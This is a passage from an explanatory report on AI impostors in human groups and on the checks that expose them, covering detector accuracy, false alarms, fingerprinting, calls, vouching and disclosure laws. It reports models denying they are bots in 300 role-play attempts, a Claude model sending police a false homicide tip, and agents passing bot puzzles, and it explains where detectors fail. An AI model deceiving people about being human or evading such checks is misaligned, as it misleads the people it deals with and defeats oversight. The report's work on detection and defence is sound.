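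People also supplied much of the social judgement. They read the Reddit comments before posting them, took the video calls on the dating apps, and decided whom to approach in Syria. Success by a person and a model together is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone. The dating personas and the Telegram impersonation come closest to showing that, but the personas dealt with strangers and the impersonation relied on a real man's reputation.

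None of these cases shows an AI agent hiring or recruiting people on its own initiative. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) describes a smaller incident, in which an AI model posed as someone who knew about an unsolved killing and sent the police a tip through a single form. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) identifies the model as Claude and reports that a spam filter stopped the message before it reached detectives, so no one had the chance to believe it.

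The evidence differs between open groups and groups that vet their members. Reddit, X and the dating apps let almost anyone in, so an account there shows only that someone created it. After joining, a persona usually gains only something small, such as a delta on Reddit or some paid messages. Employers ask for more and give more in return, and the impostors who got past them were people with a model's help. Blanchard may be an exception, depending on how much of the work a person did, but the editors who bought Blanchard's articles never had to work beside the writer.

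None of the cases here involves a close-knit group that admitted a model as a newcomer and kept it for months, believing it was human. Unwritten rules should matter most in that situation. It is also the least likely to produce a public record, because a small group of friends doesn't issue public statements and may never discover the deception.

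## Which checks expose a machine impostor

A group that suspected a newcomer was a machine would probably start by rereading the newcomer's messages, but most people do little better than chance at recognizing machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a machine had written a self-description, the sort of text a newcomer posts on the first day. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. In other research the study cites, training raised readers' accuracy to only about 55 percent.

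Professional knowledge doesn't help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes 45 psychologists and psychotherapists who could not tell a model's advice from an expert's, and 63 university lecturers who recognised 57 percent of machine-written thesis-style excerpts. Tiredness also makes detection harder. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging news texts improved over the first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 they became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake". A moderator working through a long queue of suspicious posts might do the same.

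Experience with the models helps far more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people judge whether 300 English articles were written by humans or machines. Half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, all several generations behind the models of late 2026. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used models for writing caught 57 percent of the machine-written ones and mislabeled about 52 percent of the human ones, yet were quite confident in their judgments. Five people who often used models for writing caught 93 percent and mislabeled 3 or 4 percent. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong on one article.

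The practised readers knew which words models overuse and noticed vague, optimistic endings, while the others suspected any fancy word and any neutral tone. But skill at spotting machine text can become outdated. One of the five practised readers, who relied heavily on signs of informality, caught at least 87 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 17 percent of the straightforward ones by o1-pro, which was new at the time. The articles also ran to as many as 1,000 words, whereas a line in a group chat gives even a good reader very little evidence.

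### What software can tell from text

The best detection software is now better than nearly any reader. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model of late 2026, on 36,427 documents. Each caught 97 percent of the fully machine-written documents. Among 9,687 English documents reliably attributed to humans, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but that is no reason to doubt the Gemini result.

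The documents averaged 751 words, whereas the people in TuringHotel's chat rooms wrote about five words per message. Length matters because many detectors score each token for how machine-like it is and then take the average. An average over a few tokens jumps about more than an average over many, so more human texts stray over the line by accident. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give the resulting false-alarm rate as

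α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length for which the detector's threshold was set, n is the length of the text being checked, and z is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to the intended rate. For an intended rate of 1 percent, z is 2.33. If n is a quarter of n₀, the square root is one half, so the actual rate is 1 − Φ(1.16), or about 12 percent.

The formula assumes that human texts get the same average score at every length. This was true of Binoculars, a free detector. With a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of 200-token human passages, it flagged 29 percent of 10-token ones. The average changed with length for two other detectors, which then gave fewer false alarms on short passages but missed more machine text.

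Setting a separate threshold for each text length fixes the false alarms, but detectors still miss many machine-written passages, especially short ones. With false alarms held to about 5 percent, Binoculars caught 59 percent of machine-written passages of 200 tokens and 10.5 percent of those with 10 tokens. The passages came from two small models, far weaker than those of late 2026, and commercial detectors may do better. The choice of detector also matters a great deal. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set a detector called RADAR to flag 1 percent of full-length human texts. At that setting, it flagged 61 percent of human texts cut to 50 words.

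A group or platform can detect impostors more reliably by judging each account on many messages at once. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, using the fox8 network of Twitter bots from 2023. Given one post by a bot and one by a person, their detector rated the bot's post as more likely to be machine-written 72 percent of the time. With 20 messages from each account, the figure rose to about 97 percent. Those bots were crude by today's standards, and the researchers warn that better ones may be much harder to catch. Still, an impostor that spends months in a community leaves far more text to examine than one that talks to a stranger for ten minutes.

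Software is unreliable for checking whether an impersonator's messages sound like the real person. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. For 166 accounts whose style the model had learned well, it then attributed at least one of two imitations to the right account 45 percent of the time. A stylistic match found by software is therefore weak evidence of identity, although the test did not check whether the imitations would fool people who know the user.

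Content filters check what a message says, regardless of who wrote it, and are nearly useless for exposing a machine impostor. Gressel and colleagues tested filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google on 250 simulated week-long conversations in which romance scammers build trust. The filters flagged between 2 and 19 percent of the conversations, always for something harmless, such as a friendly remark about awkwardness that one filter classified as harassment. Meta's filter had caught 98 percent of simulated tax scams, which contain threats, but messages that are only friendly contain nothing harmful to detect.

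### One impostor among two hundred

A group that runs a check on everyone needs to know how likely a flagged member is to be an impostor, and that depends mostly on how rare impostors are. On one batch of articles, one of Russell's practised readers caught 87 percent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. Suppose a group of 200 people contains one impostor and uses a check this good. The share of flagged people who are impostors is

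(0.87 × 1) ÷ (0.87 × 1 + 0.10 × 199) = 0.87 ÷ 20.77

or about 4 percent. The check flags about 21 people, and about 20 of them are real.

Catching more impostors hardly helps, because even a check that caught every one would be right about fewer than 5 percent of the people it flagged. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent, which Gemini 4 Carbon managed on long documents, would raise that share to 98 percent. But a slightly less strict check can easily lose that advantage. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero, another commercial detector, rarely flagged human essays as "AI", but its false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

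If a second check of the same quality made mistakes unrelated to the first's, applying it only to the people the first one flagged would raise the share of flagged people who are impostors from 4 to about 28 percent. Two checks of writing style wouldn't achieve this, because a real member whose stiff prose triggers one will probably trigger the other, so a phone call would be a better second check.

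The 20 real people are not a random sample of the group. Newcomers have written the least, so the software has the least text to judge them by, and they have no old friends in the group to vouch for them. Non-native speakers are also at risk. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60 percent of essays written for an English test for foreign students. Newer detectors may be fairer, but Janga and Zhan found that the same threshold flagged 13 percent of human-written passages from Wikipedia and 1 percent of those from news stories, so a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of writer can be badly wrong for another. Janga and Zhan recommend that nobody make a decision about an individual based on a short-text detector alone. Trokhymovych and colleagues likewise oppose using their detector to ban accounts automatically.

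A detector can also correctly identify model-written text when the person posting it is not an impostor. For example, someone who moved country last year may write a message, ask a model to correct the English, and post the model's version.

These studies did not test autistic writers, but such checks risk mistaking them for machines. Some autistic people write formally, take remarks literally or miss hints, and Russell's inexperienced readers took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine. A group that treats a missed joke as evidence would suspect such people before it suspected a fluent model. They may have spent years being told that they sound wrong, and it would hurt to be called a machine by people they hoped to befriend.

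### What a platform can see

An account leaves technical traces as well as messages. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) studied web agents, which are AI systems that operate a browser. They built test websites, sent six web agents and older automation programs to them, and also visited the sites themselves. For each visit, they recorded the network address, how the browser set up its encrypted connection, and details of the browser and device.

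A sorting program then tried to identify what had made each visit. It was right 60 percent of the time from network information alone, 93 percent from browser details alone, and 99.3 percent from everything together. All six agents were distinguishable from the humans, so the sites could have recognised them. But two of them, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running on a 2025 Claude model, got past every standard defence on the sites, including puzzles meant to stop bots.

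The human visits all came from two of the researchers' own computers, so it is unclear how well the method would distinguish agents from ordinary people, who use a huge variety of devices. Only the platform can see these traces, not the members of a group chat. The traces also identify the software that operates the browser, not the author of the text. If a person reads a model's replies on one screen and types them into a phone, the traces will show only that a person is using a phone.

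Platforms also look at whom an account is connected to. Simulated bot networks have tended to contain an unusual number of accounts with very few followers. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, simulated 1,000 bots with more realistic connections and mixed them with 1,000 real accounts. Three detectors that use connection patterns were right 86 to 88 percent of the time on a plainer version of the network, but only 69 to 74 percent of the time on the more realistic one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The bots ran on very small models, but the result depends more on the structure of the network than on how well the bots wrote. The detectors were not very reliable on real data either, scoring 74 to 82 percent on a large set of Twitter accounts.

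### Questions, calls and meetings

Members can ask directly, but this did not expose any of the models that Gressel and colleagues tested. They instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, all now well over a year old, to play human characters, then asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" In 300 attempts, the models always denied it or dodged the question. One participant in the week-long trial had asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. The researchers suggest setting tasks that people do better than models, such as certain kinds of counting, but the list of such tasks has become much shorter since then.

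A question about shared surroundings is better, as the children in DoppelBot found when one of them asked about the colour of the wall. But those copies could not see the room. Many current models can interpret pictures, so one with access to a camera could answer, as could one with a helper in the room. People who have never been in the same place cannot use this check.

A voice or video call still stops an operator who hasn't prepared for one, but it no longer proves that a contact is who they claim to be. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which, according to the police, the colleagues he saw were deepfakes. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that scammers used deepfake software or a human stand-in for the rare video call. The dating company that Anthropic investigated employed real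 people to handle calls. A call is a better test of an existing friend than of a stranger, because the friend's family can say whether he is where he claims to be, and nobody knows what the stranger should look like.

Meeting in person is the only check in this list that a language model cannot pass by itself. It shows that a human exists, but very little about what that person wants. The undercover officers in London, for example, met their comrades every week for years. If the impostor is a machine, the person who turns up may also not be the one who writes the messages, so it would help for members to bring up something from the chat and see whether the visitor can follow the conversation.

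The value of vouching depends on how the voucher knows the newcomer. If a member says he went to school with her, he gives the group evidence that no model could have produced. If he says they've been chatting online for a year and she's lovely, he is relying on the same kind of evidence as everyone else. Neither statement helps if an impostor has taken over the member's account, because the impostor can then vouch for anyone.

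### What stays expensive

Language models have made several old costly signals worthless because impostors can now produce them at little expense. Suppose a forum opens its private channel to anyone who has written 200 useful posts. A keen member might value access at £400 and the effort of writing the posts at £100, while an impostor could have a model write them for perhaps £2. Doubling the requirement would add another £100 for the member but only £2 for the impostor, so raising it further would drive away real members long before it deterred impostors. Patience is also easy to fake now, since a persona can be pleasant every day for a year without anyone spending a year on it.

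The rowing club that asks for winter mornings of repairs is much better protected, because no chatbot can mend a boathouse roof. A body is still hard for an impostor to obtain, and so is the backing of a member who would lose friends by vouching for a fraud. A legal identity that survives a check of documents against a face is expensive, but the scam workers' bosses bought identities good enough to open social media profiles for $70 to $100.

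The operator can hire an accomplice to attend in person. The club then faces much the same problem as before language models existed, a thief who sends someone to the repairs. But hiring accomplices is hard to do at scale. Writing 200 posts in each of a thousand forums costs about £2,000. Sending someone to each of a thousand boathouses for ten mornings, at £60 a morning, costs £600,000 and takes a great many people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

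An accomplice also defeats checks that look for machine-written text. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged that a person had written the prose in every one, and it recognized that the ideas were a machine's in 98 percent. The other late-2026 models from the leading labs did so in 30 to 80 percent. The test included few such stories, and a plot gives more evidence of where its ideas came from than small talk does.

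The North Korean programmers worked in roughly this way. A person held the job, and a model explained the office jokes. Meeting newcomers, checking their documents and calling their referees would give a group no particular advantage against such a pair. The group would still have to catch the person out, as groups did before.

### Disclosure laws and proof of personhood

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant for talking to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark machine-generated text so that software can detect it, though older systems get extra time and tools that only help with ordinary editing are exempt. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The disclosure duty does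 not cover systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, so European police could in principle run undercover AI personas.

American state laws are narrower. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It doesn't cover an operator who only wants to read a private chat. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a consumer clearly asks. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user could take it for human.

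These rules should work on identifiable companies, and could have changed how the dating company advertised its "entirely human" personas if it had operated under them. They are less likely to work on fraudsters and intelligence services, which already break more serious laws and can run models on their own computers, where no provider can add or enforce a label. A disclosure law may even make an undisclosed machine slightly more convincing, if people come to assume that anything without a label is human.

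Proof of personhood instead puts the burden on people, who use a credential to show that they are real and have not already claimed one, ideally without revealing who they are. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues one after photographing a person's irises. People can lend or sell their credentials, so this would not stop a single persona, but an operator who wanted a thousand personas would need a thousand willing people.

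The main objection to iris-based credentials is privacy. Nobody can replace their irises after a leak, and whoever issues the credential may be able to connect accounts that their owner has good reason to keep separate. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there in March 2024. Careful cryptography can let people prove that they hold a credential without showing which one, but they still have to trust the issuer during the scan. Groups for abuse survivors or political exiles would have the most to fear from infiltrators, but also from any disclosure of who joined.

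Fayolle and colleagues expect websites to rely more on a less intrusive alternative, in which a device's hardware confirms that the device is genuine. Marek's friends would then know that a message came from a real phone, but they would still have to work out who was holding it.
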